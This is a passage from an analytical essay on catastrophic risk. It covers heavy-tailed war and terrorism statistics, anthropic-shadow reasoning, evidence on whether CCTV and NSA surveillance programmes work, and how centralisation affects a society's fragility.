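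The worst wars have also come to kill a larger share of the world's population. According to the same essay, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, but several in each later century did. A reader replied that early wars may have been just as destructive for the people in them. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 per cent of the country's population but barely affected the world total. On this view, the change is that more countries now fight at the same time. Manheim's modern farms have the same problem, because everyone suffers together and nobody is left to help.

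Critics also argued that rapid-fire guns and explosives have greatly increased the number of people one attacker can kill, even if the balance between states has stayed the same. This contradicts Kelly's claim, which Hanson quotes, that a lone person can kill no more people now than one could 2,000 years ago. Neither side offers a data series.

### Why quiet decades prove little

A very small number of wars account for most war deaths, so a few quiet decades are weak evidence that the world has become safer. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this with a world in which Americans have their real average height, but their heights are distributed like the sizes of wars. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A visitor could walk past thousands of people without seeing a giant,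 just as decades can pass without a very large war.

Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that events far larger than the typical one are rare but not negligible. Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, with battle deaths ranging from 1,000 to the 16.6 million of the Second World War. The larger ones fit a power law, in which the frequency of wars that kill *x* people is proportional to x^(−α). He estimates α at 1.53. The chance that a war is at least as large as *x* follows from this:

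Pr(X ≥ x) ∝ x^(−(α − 1)) = x^(−0.53)

If *x* becomes ten times larger, the chance falls to 10^(−0.53), or about 30 per cent, of what it was. Wars that kill at least ten times as many people are therefore only about 3.4 times rarer.

Many scholars think that the world entered a "long peace" after the Second World War. Clauset tested this by counting wars that killed at least 26,625 people in battle. On average, one began every 2.7 years between 1914 and 1939, but only every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. He then simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, and 62 per cent of them contained a lull at least as long and as peaceful. The lull would have to continue for about another hundred years before it was convincing evidence that the risk had fallen. His result makes a dramatic fall unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the risk is unchanged. If the risk is unchanged, the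 chance of another war at least as deadly as the Second World War is about 43 per cent per century.

People have been too hopeful about quiet periods before. *Forecasting* (2020) quotes a nineteenth-century writer who thought that nearly forty years of peace were "a circumstance unparalleled" in world affairs, but both world wars came in the following century.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar conclusion from 565 conflicts since AD 1, including civil wars and the violence of some dictatorships. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came about 93 years apart on average, but the gaps were so irregular that sixty years without one is very weak evidence that they have become rarer. Their "shape parameter" of about 1.5 is close to Clauset's α but measures something different. The exponent that corresponds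 to his 0.53 is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, which implies that conflicts at least ten times as deadly are about 4.6 times rarer.

Both exponents are below 1, so the average death toll of a war would be infinite if the curve continued for ever. The curve has to stop because no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb corrected for this limit and scaled each conflict's death toll to today's population. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths on that scale, they estimate a true average of about 37 million. This is twice the average in the historical record, which is misleadingly low because the rarest and worst events may not have happened yet.

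Cirillo and Taleb's list contains one conflict that would pass Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity killed. They estimate that China's Three Kingdoms wars killed about 19 per cent of the people then alive, though over several decades and without modern weapons. Figures this old are very uncertain. For a later Chinese rebellion, historians long relied on tax censuses, whose totals may have fallen partly because there were fewer officials to count people. Cirillo and Taleb checked that such errors make little difference to their exponent, but an error could easily move the Three Kingdoms wars below the threshold.

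Clauset warns against dividing war deaths by world population, as the graph Tabarrok uses does. Doing so assumes, for example, that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. World population has also grown so fast that dividing by it makes almost any steady series appear to fall. This is a serious problem for anyone asking whether people have become less warlike, but the share of humanity that dies is what matters to someone worried about the end of civilisation.

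Past frequencies may also be a poor guide if leaders have less time to stop a war from growing. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) studied how deaths changed from year to year in wars between 1946 and 2008. A war's length explained little of its death toll. One rebellion in Ethiopia had killed about 650 people in 25 years, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million in four. The largest wars became so large because the fighting intensified. A tenfold rise in deaths from one year to the next was about as likely as a tenfold fall. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states remained at risk of growing.

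*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the Cuban missile crisis at ten times its real speed, lasting 31 hours and giving President Kennedy 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a much riskier course. If AI speeds up events but not leaders' thinking, escalation could become more common than it was in the years that Clauset and colleagues studied.

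### States and small groups as killers

Terrorist attacks also have a heavy tail, but a thinner one than wars. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analysed 9,101 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2006 and estimated α at 2.38. Attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are therefore about 24 times rarer (10^1.38 ≈ 24).

The attacks of 11 September 2001 fit the same curve as smaller attacks, although many people regard them as a freak event. The records include 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people. With an exponent of 1.38, the expected number that kill at least 2,749, the toll in New York, is 547 × (2,749/12)^(−1.38), or about 0.3. The chance of at least one such attack in the 38 years covered was therefore roughly one in four. The same calculation gives about 1 in 11,000 for an attack that kills a million. That is reassuring only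 if future terrorists have the same weapons, because the curve describes the results of guns, bombs and hijacked aircraft. It can't be used to predict what a small group could do with an engineered virus.

The 9,101 attacks killed about 40,000 people. The averages that Clauset, Walter and colleagues give for 38 wars between states and 191 civil wars since 1946 imply about 7.5 million battle deaths, almost 200 times as many. The comparison is rough because the terrorism records cover fewer years and leave out many domestic attacks before 1998, while the war figures leave out civilian deaths and include killings by rebels in civil wars. But wars between states alone account for about 3.5 million of the deaths, so these problems are too small to explain the gap.

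Governments have also killed many people outside battle. The best-known estimate for the twentieth century, by the political scientist Rudolph Rummel, is well over 100 million. Critics say he combined published estimates of very uneven quality, and the total also depends on whether it includes famines that governments caused, such as the one during China's Great Leap Forward. But even 10 million deaths would be about 250 times the recorded toll of terrorism.

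States have therefore been far deadlier than small groups, but they have also had far more soldiers, money and weapons. The case for monitoring individuals depends on what small groups would do if they had comparable means. At least one group, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, tried hard to get them. It came to believe that it should hasten the apocalypse, which puts it close to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, except that its members expected to survive. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology.

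In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly released agents it hoped would work as biological weapons, but apparently harmed nobody. Even members who accidentally exposed themselves stayed well. Its chemical weapons did work. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999). The death toll was about three times that of an average deadly terrorist attack, but far from apocalyptic.

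Bleek attributes the cult's biological failure partly to a lack of practical skill with living organisms, which supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that skill has been the main obstacle to biological weapons. But the cult was also careless and easily distracted, and a more patient group might get further. Its leaders kept trying after each failure. Police took samples after neighbours complained of a smell, but didn't test them until after the attack on the underground. CNAS (2011), a Washington think tank that published interviews with former members, relayed a comparison with Russian roulette, in which many chambers are harmless "but some chambers are loaded".

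The Soviet Union had the skill that Aum lacked. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and concluded that the anthrax had escaped from there. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military didn't tell even the local health authorities about the leak, though they might have saved more lives had they known. Closer surveillance of the city's residents would not have prevented the leak, because the dangerous material belonged to the government.

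### Whether survival is evidence of safety

No record of past disasters can include one that killed everyone, because nobody would be alive to study it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that could kill all observers, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

In their example, each period of history has a 50 per cent chance of a huge eruption, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption. The probability that a period has no eruption is therefore 0.5, and the probability that it has one that people survive is 0.05. Survivors would find eruptions in only 0.05/0.55, or one in eleven, of their past periods. The true rate is 5.5 times the rate in their records.

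Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but not the conclusion. Worlds with frequent deadly eruptions rarely have survivors, so the existence of survivors is evidence that eruptions are rare. He shows that the two effects cancel out and that people can trust the observed rate if the record is long enough.

Suppose that survivors look back over eleven periods and find one eruption. Given that they survived, this record is 3.9 times more probable if the true rate is one in two than if it is one in eleven. But the chance of surviving all eleven periods is only 0.14 per cent at the higher rate, compared with 39 per cent at the lower one, which is about 280 times higher. Together, these figures favour the lower rate by 280/3.9, or about 72 to 1. Getting one head in eleven coin tosses would give exactly the same reason to think that heads was unlikely.

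Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance. She would still exist if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so she could have observed any possible history of the planet. Yet she has the same geological evidence as people on Earth, and he sees no reason for them to draw different conclusions from it.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* objects that the argument works only with a very specific choice of "reference class", the group of observers that people imagine they could have been part of. Bostrom himself had argued that such reasoning deserves trust only if its conclusion doesn't depend much on this choice.

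If Thomas is right, survival is ordinary evidence, and it is stronger the longer people have faced the danger. Humans have survived natural disasters for about 200,000 years, which is strong evidence that the natural risk of extinction is very low. They have lived with nuclear weapons only since 1945. If the yearly risk of a nuclear catastrophe that killed everyone had been 5 per cent, humanity would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting until 2026. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance would have been 44 per cent, and with 0.1 per cent it would have been 92 per cent. Survival is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent, but it favours 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only about two to one, and there is no record of survival to draw on for weapons that nobody has built yet.

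## How much harm the monitoring of people prevents

Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of today's surveillance technology could plausibly prevent a considerable share of the attacks he fears from individuals and small groups. No state has tried this, but governments have run smaller systems for decades, and researchers and official reviewers have evaluated some of them.

### Four steps from recording to arrest

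To stop an attack by watching people, a system has to collect information about the attacker, classify it as suspicious, have someone review the alarm, and intervene in time. In the High-tech Panopticon, freedom tags collect the information, software classifies it, freedom officers review the alarms, and the police intervene.

Monitoring can fail at any step between detecting a plot and stopping it. A plotter may work where there are no sensors, or the software may mistake a weapon for a radio. An officer who has dismissed many false alarms may dismiss a real one, and the police may arrive too late. In the Aum Shinrikyo case, the police had collected samples but tested them too late, so collecting more would not have helped.

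An attacker gets through if any one of the four steps fails, so the success rates multiply. If each step works 99 per cent of the time, the system stops about 96 per cent of attackers (0.99⁴), and about 315 out of 8,000 get through. Stopping 99.9 per cent of them would require each step to fail no more than about once in 4,000 attempts.

### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms if what it tests for is rare enough. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotters, and that a test flags 99.9 per cent of plotters and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 7,992 plotters and misses 8, but it also flags about 8 million innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of the people flagged is a plotter.

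Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the chance that an alarm is correct depends on how common plotters are. If there were only 80 plotters, the test would still flag 8 million innocent people, and about one alarm in 100,000 would be correct.

Bostrom expects a frightened public to accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. That ratio would allow about 800,000 mistakes, so the test could wrongly flag only about 1 person in 10,000, a tenth of the error rate in the example. If there were 80 plotters, the limit would be about 1 in a million.

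Error rates also depend on how often the system judges each person. A freedom tag monitors its wearer all day, every day. If the software judged everyone in the world afresh each day and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent people each time, it would raise 8 million false alarms a day, or almost 3 billion a year. To flag only 1 innocent person in 10,000 over a year, it could make only one such mistake in about 3.65 million daily judgements.

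### Whether repeated checks and AI can reduce the errors

Supporters of monitoring can reply that an alarm can lead to another check instead of prison. Suppose everyone flagged by the first test takes a second one that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes. About 8,000 innocent people would be flagged by both, along with 7,984 plotters. A third such test would leave only about 8 innocent people and 7,976 plotters. However, the three tests together would miss 24 plotters, compared with 8 for the first test alone.

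The extra reviews could also be affordable. If an officer needs ten minutes per alarm, 8 million alarms take 1.3 million hours, which is a year's work for about 750 people. Even if that many alarms came in every day, about 167,000 officers on duty could handle them, a modest number for a system with a budget of $1.1 trillion a year. Artificial intelligence could reduce the cost further. In November 2026 a coalition of civil liberties groups warned Congress that AI makes it cheaper and easier than ever for the government to analyse Americans' data, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*

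But repeated checks often repeat the same mistakes. A chemistry teacher who buys glassware and reads about poisons may look suspicious every time. If a tenth of the 8 million false alarms were about people like this, whose lawful activities closely resemble preparations for an attack, about 800,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion however many times the software checked them, or a hundred for every plotter.

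An AI reviewer has the same problem if it looks at the same video as the software that raised the alarm or learned from the same examples. To tell the teacher from the plotter, someone needs new information, perhaps from a visit to the laboratory, and getting it takes much longer than ten minutes. Plotters can also cause repeated mistakes on purpose. If they discover that the software ignores people who seem to be cooking, they can work in a kitchen, and the system may keep missing them for the same reason.

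Repeated observation is most useful when an attack takes a long time to prepare. If a system has a 2 per cent chance of noticing a plot on any given day, independently of other days, it has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of noticing a team that needs a year to build a bomb before they finish. But Bostrom imagines a bomb that anyone could make at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and the same system would catch only about 2 per cent of the people who made one. Monitoring is therefore least reliable against the simplest weapons, which the most people could make.

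### What cameras do to ordinary crime

Monitoring can prevent harm by deterring people who expect to be caught, by detecting attempts early enough to stop them, or by helping investigators identify the offender afterwards. Identifying the offender prevents harm only if that person would have struck again or if the arrest discourages others.

Closed-circuit television (CCTV) can do all of these, and many studies have measured its effects. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 40 years of research and combined the results of 76 studies. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*, the review included a study only if cameras were the main measure and researchers had counted crimes before and after they were installed, both in places that got cameras and in places that didn't. Each area also needed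 at least 20 crimes beforehand.

Crime fell by 13 per cent in places with cameras compared with those without, according to a summary of the review in the College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*. Drug crime fell by 20 per cent, and vehicle and property crime by 14 per cent each, but neither the 29 studies of violent crime nor the six studies of disorder showed a significant effect overall. Crime fell by 37 per cent in car parks and by 12 per cent in residential areas, while the 33 studies of town and city centres showed no significant effect overall.

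Crime mostly didn't shift from monitored areas to nearby ones. Of the 50 studies where this could be checked, six found that it had, and 15 found that crime had fallen in the nearby areas as well.

Some of the effect may come from other measures. Crime fell by 34 per cent where authorities combined cameras with several other improvements, such as better lighting and fences. Cameras had no significant effect on their own or with just one other measure. The estimates have also shrunk as researchers have done more studies. An earlier review, from 2009, found a fall of 16 per cent overall and 51 per cent in car parks.

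Reviews disagree about where cameras work best. In 2017 the researcher Alexandrie reviewed seven randomised or natural experiments, which better separate the effect of cameras from other causes. Crime fell by 24 to 28 per cent on public streets and in city underground stations, but the experiments found no effect in car parks, where Piza and colleagues had found the largest one. Seven experiments are too few to overturn the larger review, but they are a reason to doubt that cameras would cut crime in other car parks by 37 per cent.

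There is clearer evidence that cameras work better when staff watch them and respond. Crime fell by 15 per cent where staff watched the cameras live, whereas schemes without live monitoring had no significant effect. In a randomised trial of 38 camera schemes, the police gave some schemes an extra operator and two patrol cars that responded only to what the operator saw. Violent crime and disorder fell significantly in those areas compared with the others. This suggests that cameras can reduce violence if somebody watches and responds quickly, although the trial doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the extra patrols.

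None of the reviews tested why cameras reduce crime. The College of Policing lists several possible reasons, including fear of being caught, faster help from security staff and more careful behaviour by the public. Its summary doesn't cover how often recordings help the police solve crimes. The 13 per cent figure therefore leaves out some of the benefits of cameras, and it doesn't show how much of the fall in crime was due to deterrence.

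### The NSA's telephone records

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers called each other, when and for how long, but not what people said. From 2006, a special court approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The public learned of the programme in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it.

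Analysts began with a phone number they had reason to connect to terrorism. They could then look up everyone who had been in contact with that number, those people's contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each person had 100 contacts and no two people shared any, these three steps would reach about a million people. Real contacts overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but nearly everyone in the network would still be innocent. The base-rate problem therefore remains even when a search begins with a real terrorist.

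The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US government agency, examined the programme in 2013 and published its report in January 2014. Its five members received classified briefings and documents, watched a demonstration at the NSA, and let the intelligence agencies check the facts in parts of the draft. *Statement of David Medine* (2014), the chairman's summary for Congress, says the board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. The board also knew of no case in which the programme had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack.

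In seven years, the records had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect. He wasn't planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. Otherwise the programme mostly gave investigators more leads about people they already suspected, or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. The board concluded that the programme largely duplicated the FBI's own work and recommended ending it. Two members disagreed with two of the report's twelve recommendations and with some of its analysis.

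Defenders of such programmes can say that they are a kind of insurance, and that seven years without a success don't prove them worthless. How convincing this is depends on how often the programme was supposed to help. If it had a one-in-three chance each year of making a concrete difference, seven years without a success would happen only about 6 per cent of the time. If the chance was one in ten, such a run would happen about 48 per cent of the time. The board's finding is therefore good evidence against the claim that the programme helps every few years, but weak evidence against the claim that it helps once a decade or less often.

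The insurance argument still has a serious weakness. The programme was meant to help stop ordinary terrorist plots, which are much more common than attempts to destroy civilisation. If it rarely or never did, its supporters would need some other reason to expect it to help stop the rarer attempts.

### The evidence for Section 702

The United States also runs a more targeted programme under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Intelligence agencies choose foreigners they believe are outside the country and require American companies to hand over these targets' calls, emails and other messages, including those exchanged with Americans. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

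The oversight board reviewed this programme later in 2014 and judged it much more favourably. It concluded that the information had been "valuable and effective" in protecting national security (quoted in *PCLOB*, a privacy blog post by Dissent, 2014). The board counted about 20 cases in which the programme had helped an existing investigation and 30 in which it had led to a new one (*Oversight board that condemned NSA phone surveillance says PRISM is legal*, thevergetoday.pages.dev). Together these cases led to well over a hundred arrests for terrorism-related offences. Those arrested included Najibullah Zazi, who had planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009.

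These counts are evidence that the programme detects plots, though they probably overstate the harm it prevented. A terrorism-related arrest doesn't always stop an attack, and investigators might have found some of the suspects by other means. But the board's favourable verdict probably wasn't just deference to the agencies, because the same board had applied a demanding standard to the telephone records a few months earlier.

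Section 702 gives investigators the content of messages, which may explain much of its advantage. Targeting also reduces the base-rate problem. Suppose earlier detective work has narrowed the search to 350,000 people, of whom 350 are plotters. A test that catches 99.9 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of others would flag about 350 plotters and 350 other people. Half of its alarms would be right, compared with one in a thousand if it were applied to everyone in the world. However, if there were 8,000 plotters in total, the other 7,650 would not be on the list, and they could easily include a person who makes a weapon alone and never contacts a known suspect.

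More recent evidence is less independent. The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (April 2026), issued by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, largely praised the programme. The board had only one member by then because the government had removed the others the year before, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The government also says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702, but this figure measures how much officials use the programme rather than how much harm it prevents.

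Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. The House of Representatives had voted in April to renew it until 2029, but the Senate refused by 52 votes to 47 to take up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The day before the law lapsed, the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports. Congress had not restored the law by early December.

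Collection continued through the lapse because a court had approved another year of it in March, and that approval remains valid until March 2027. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that the number of messages collected had not fallen substantially. Months without a major attack would therefore not show whether the programme is necessary. In KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), Glenn Gerstell, a former chief lawyer of the NSA, said that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could so easily avoid.

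Much of the dispute in Congress is about the review step, in which the FBI searches the collected messages for those of Americans without a warrant. Critics want a court to approve these searches first. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* cites FBI figures showing that the number of searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. If nearly all of the earlier searches had been essential, this 94 per cent cut should have done serious damage. But the FBI may have dropped the least useful searches first, so the fall doesn't show how valuable the remaining ones are.

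The later figures may also be too low. Press reports cited by IBTimes UK say that in March 2026 the court that supervises the programme objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approval and records that the law requires. If analysts used these filters instead of making recorded searches, searching fell by less than the figures show.

### From ordinary crime to catastrophe

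Where the results for ordinary crime depend on deterrence, they apply poorly to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. A camera can deter someone who steals from cars because they want to keep the money and stay out of prison. Members of the residual might still fear being stopped before they finish, but a recording that identifies them afterwards gives them little reason to hold back. They would also have more reason than a thief to travel to a place without cameras, so the low displacement in the CCTV studies is not very reassuring.

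Investigating an attack afterwards helps if the attackers fail at first or strike repeatedly. A good investigation of any of Aum Shinrikyo's early failures might have saved lives. Knowing who released a pathogen that kills billions would help very little.

Detection carries over best from ordinary crime to catastrophic plots, but it would be very hard to know in advance how well a system detects such plots. Camera operators can learn from thousands of thefts, whereas a system that looks for people who want to end civilisation would have few real examples to learn from, so its designers would have to rely on staged ones. They could easily measure its false alarms, because there are plenty of innocent people to test it on. But to be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than one plotter in a thousand, they would have to see it catch about 3,000 real plotters in a row.

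Imperfect monitoring can still be valuable if attacks are difficult. If 8,000 attackers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per year, the yearly chance of a disaster is 55 per cent. Stopping 13 per cent of them, to borrow the figure for CCTV, would reduce that to about 50 per cent, and stopping 99 per cent would reduce it to 0.8 per cent. But if anyone who tried could release a pathogen that kills billions, the 80 attackers left after 99 per cent were stopped would all succeed, and the result would be as bad as with no monitoring. Realistic monitoring could therefore do a lot of good while mass destruction remains difficult, but it might fail in the situation in which Bostrom thinks universal monitoring could be necessary.

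## Why centralisation can make a society more or less fragile

An authority strong enough to stop most attackers can also fail, and its failures may do more damage than a weaker authority's. Whether it makes a society safer depends largely on how many local failures the society could survive and whether those failures tend to happen together.

### Losses that grow faster than shocks

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, explain fragility with a coffee cup. Several light knocks harm a cup less than one knock with their combined force. If Π(z) is the effect of a shock of size *z*, written as a negative number because it is harmful, then for any *n* above 1, up to the point where the cup breaks,

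Π(nz) < n · Π(z)

They argue that for anything that has lasted, harm must grow faster than the size of the shock. Almost 8,000 earthquakes below magnitude 2 happen every day. If harm were proportional to size, these tremors would have destroyed most buildings long ago. Surviving many small shocks is therefore poor evidence that something will survive a large one.

If losses grow faster than the shocks that cause them, more variable shocks raise the average loss even when the average shock stays the same. Suppose the damage from a flood is the square of its height in metres. A two-metre flood every year does 4 units of damage a year. If the floods alternate between one metre and three, the average height is still two metres, but the average damage is 5 units a year. If they alternate between zero and four metres, the average damage is 8 units.

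Taleb and Douady's formal measure compares ordinary bad outcomes with extreme ones. Let *f(x)* be the probability density of an outcome *x*, Ω the centre of the distribution, and *K* a threshold for disaster, well below Ω:

s = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx, over all outcomes below Ω

ξ = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx, over all outcomes below K

fragility at K = ∂ξ/∂s

Here *s* measures how far outcomes fall below the centre on average, and ξ is the part of *s* due to disasters. Fragility is the rate at which ξ grows as *s* grows. A country is fragile at the famine threshold if slightly more variable harvests would cause far more famine.

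Nobody knows *f(x)* for the collapse of civilisation, but Taleb and Douady say that people can detect fragility without it by checking whether harm accelerates as the shock grows. For example, an engineer can find out whether each extra lorry makes a bridge sag by more than the previous one did, without knowing how many lorries will come.

### Ten provinces or one centre

Suppose ten independent provinces each have a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in a given decade. A central government running all ten more competently would have only a 5 per cent chance of failing, but its failure would bring down every province.

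The centre reduces the average number of provinces that collapse per decade from 1 to 0.5, but it raises the chance of losing all ten from 1 in 10 billion (0.1¹⁰) to 1 in 20.

If harm is proportional to the number of provinces lost, the centre halves the expected harm. If harm grows with the square of that number, the expected harm is 1.9 units without the centre and 5 with it. The two arrangements are about equally harmful when losing twice as many provinces does about 2.6 times as much harm. As with Manheim's modern farms, harm probably grows faster than the number of provinces lost, because a total collapse leaves no neighbours to help.

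The example assumes that the provinces can't manage without the centre. If they kept their own courts, food stores and engineers, a failure at the centre might only return them to their earlier 10 per cent risk. A central government becomes a single point of failure when the provinces lose the ability to run themselves.

In *The Calm Before the Storm*, Taleb and Treverton (2015) apply this reasoning to countries. They argue that centralisation reduces local troubles, such as provincial barons pocketing public money, but increases the risk of national disasters, such as a ruinous reform that applies everywhere. They list a centralised government as one of five sources of fragility, alongside an undiversified economy, heavy debt, a lack of political change and no record of surviving past shocks. They mainly contrasted Syria, which had seemed stable until 2011, with turbulent Lebanon, which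 they considered robust. Lebanon's financial system collapsed in 2019. They could reply that debt is on their list, but a list that can explain either outcome is a weak test of fragility.

### When one failure is enough

The example gives the opposite answer if the collapse of any one province ruins all the others. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) studied public goods whose level depends on whoever contributes least, using the example of a circular island called Anarchia. In the version in the blog post *flooding and weak link game* (2012), four people each build a dyke along their own part of the coast, and one low dyke is enough to flood the whole island. If three people build to three metres and the fourth to one, everyone has one metre of protection.

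Under this weakest-link rule, the ten provinces have a 65 per cent chance of ruin each decade (1 − 0.9¹⁰), while the centre's chance is still 5 per cent. For the provinces together to be as safe as the centre, each would have to cut its risk from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

Many dangers lie between these extremes. Without the centre, the chance of ruin is 26 per cent if two failed provinces are enough to ruin everyone, 7 per cent if it takes three, and 1.3 per cent if it takes four. With these numbers, having the centre is safer if three failures are enough, but more dangerous if it takes four.

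Much of the dispute about centralisation is about whether the world's risks are weakest-link problems, in which a single failure anywhere can harm everyone. A pathogen that could kill billions after one release is such a problem, but a bomb that destroys one city isn't. People who picture the pathogen will tend to want a strong central authority, while people who picture a bad harvest or a failed local government will tend to fear one, and both can be right about their own example.

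Hirshleifer also describes a best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts. The search for a vaccine roughly follows this rule, since one successful laboratory can supply everyone. If ten provinces each have an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a vaccine, the chance that at least one succeeds is also 65 per cent. Having many independent actors therefore increases both the chance that somebody releases a pathogen and the chance that somebody finds a vaccine.

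### Failures that happen together

Provinces are much less likely to collapse together if their failures are independent. Suppose half of each province's 10 per cent risk comes from a shared shock, such as a drought that hits them all. The chance of losing all ten is then about 5 per cent, the same as under centralisation, and the average loss is still twice as high as under centralisation. Even a shared shock with only a 1 per cent chance would make total collapse about 100 million times more likely than if the provinces failed independently.

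Shared shocks have the opposite effect in a weakest-link problem. If half of each province's risk is shared, the chance that at least one province fails falls from 65 to 45 per cent, because more of the failures happen at the same time. If all of the risk is shared, it falls to 10 per cent.

A formally decentralised country can still collapse all at once if its governments share a dependency. Ten governments that buy the same software or depend on the same port are less protected than ten that use different ones.

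### The fragile world hypothesis

Shared failures are central to Manheim's hypothesis that, if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He presents this as a fifth kind of vulnerable world, in which beneficial and mixed technologies together destroy civilisation, though none would do so alone.

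His basic model is a system that needs all of its parts. If part *i* fails with probability *Fᵢ*, and the failures are independent, the whole system fails with probability

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − Fₙ)

This is the same calculation as for the ten provinces in a weakest-link problem. Suppose a system fails if any of its parts fails, and each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing. With ten parts, the system has about a 10 per cent chance of failing, and with a hundred it has about a 63 per cent chance.

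Backups can greatly reduce this risk. If each of the hundred parts has an independent, equally reliable backup, the system's chance of failing drops to about 1 per cent. But engineers often use a nearly identical backup, which can fail for the same reason. For example, a second copy of a program contains the same bugs as the first. Manheim contrasts this with an ecosystem, where several quite different species may do the same job.

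Companies have too little reason to pay for enough protection. The worst that can happen to a company is that it goes out of business, so it ignores most of the harm its failure would do to others. Companies also tend to choose the same suppliers because doing so is efficient. Manheim cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms in which 12 to 13 per cent of the firms' direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers one step further back.

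Moderate spending on reliability might make an eventual collapse worse. If failures become rarer but remain possible, people build more things that depend on the system before it fails. By then they may have scrapped the older equipment, and the workers who knew how to use it may have retired.

Manheim says the hypothesis would be wrong if any of a few key assumptions were false. New technology must keep favouring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, people must not become so rich that they can easily afford resilience, and weaknesses must stay hard to find. Computer networks are already a partial exception because their designers planned for faults, though mainly those they expected. Manheim also mentions mathematical proofs about software as a possible counterbalance. As AI makes both flaws and proofs easier to find, the assumption that weaknesses will stay hard to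 find seems less likely to hold for software, though it may still hold for supply chains and institutions.

Manheim thinks effective global governance could plausibly reduce the risk, because resilience is a public good that companies and countries won't pay for on their own. His argument counts against depending on a single factory or server, not against central authority in general, and a central regulator might require a backup factory or server.

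### Who can approve a mistake

Centralisation also changes which mistakes a society makes. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), compared two ways of combining the judgements of people who sometimes err. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both a junior and a senior evaluator approve it. In a polyarchy, each evaluator can act alone, so the project goes ahead if either approves. If each approves it with probability *p*, independently of the other, its chance of going ahead is

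hierarchy: p²

polyarchy: p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p)

Suppose each evaluator approves 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones. The hierarchy then accepts 64 per cent of the good projects and 9 per cent of the bad ones. The polyarchy accepts 96 per cent of the good projects, but also 51 per cent of the bad ones.

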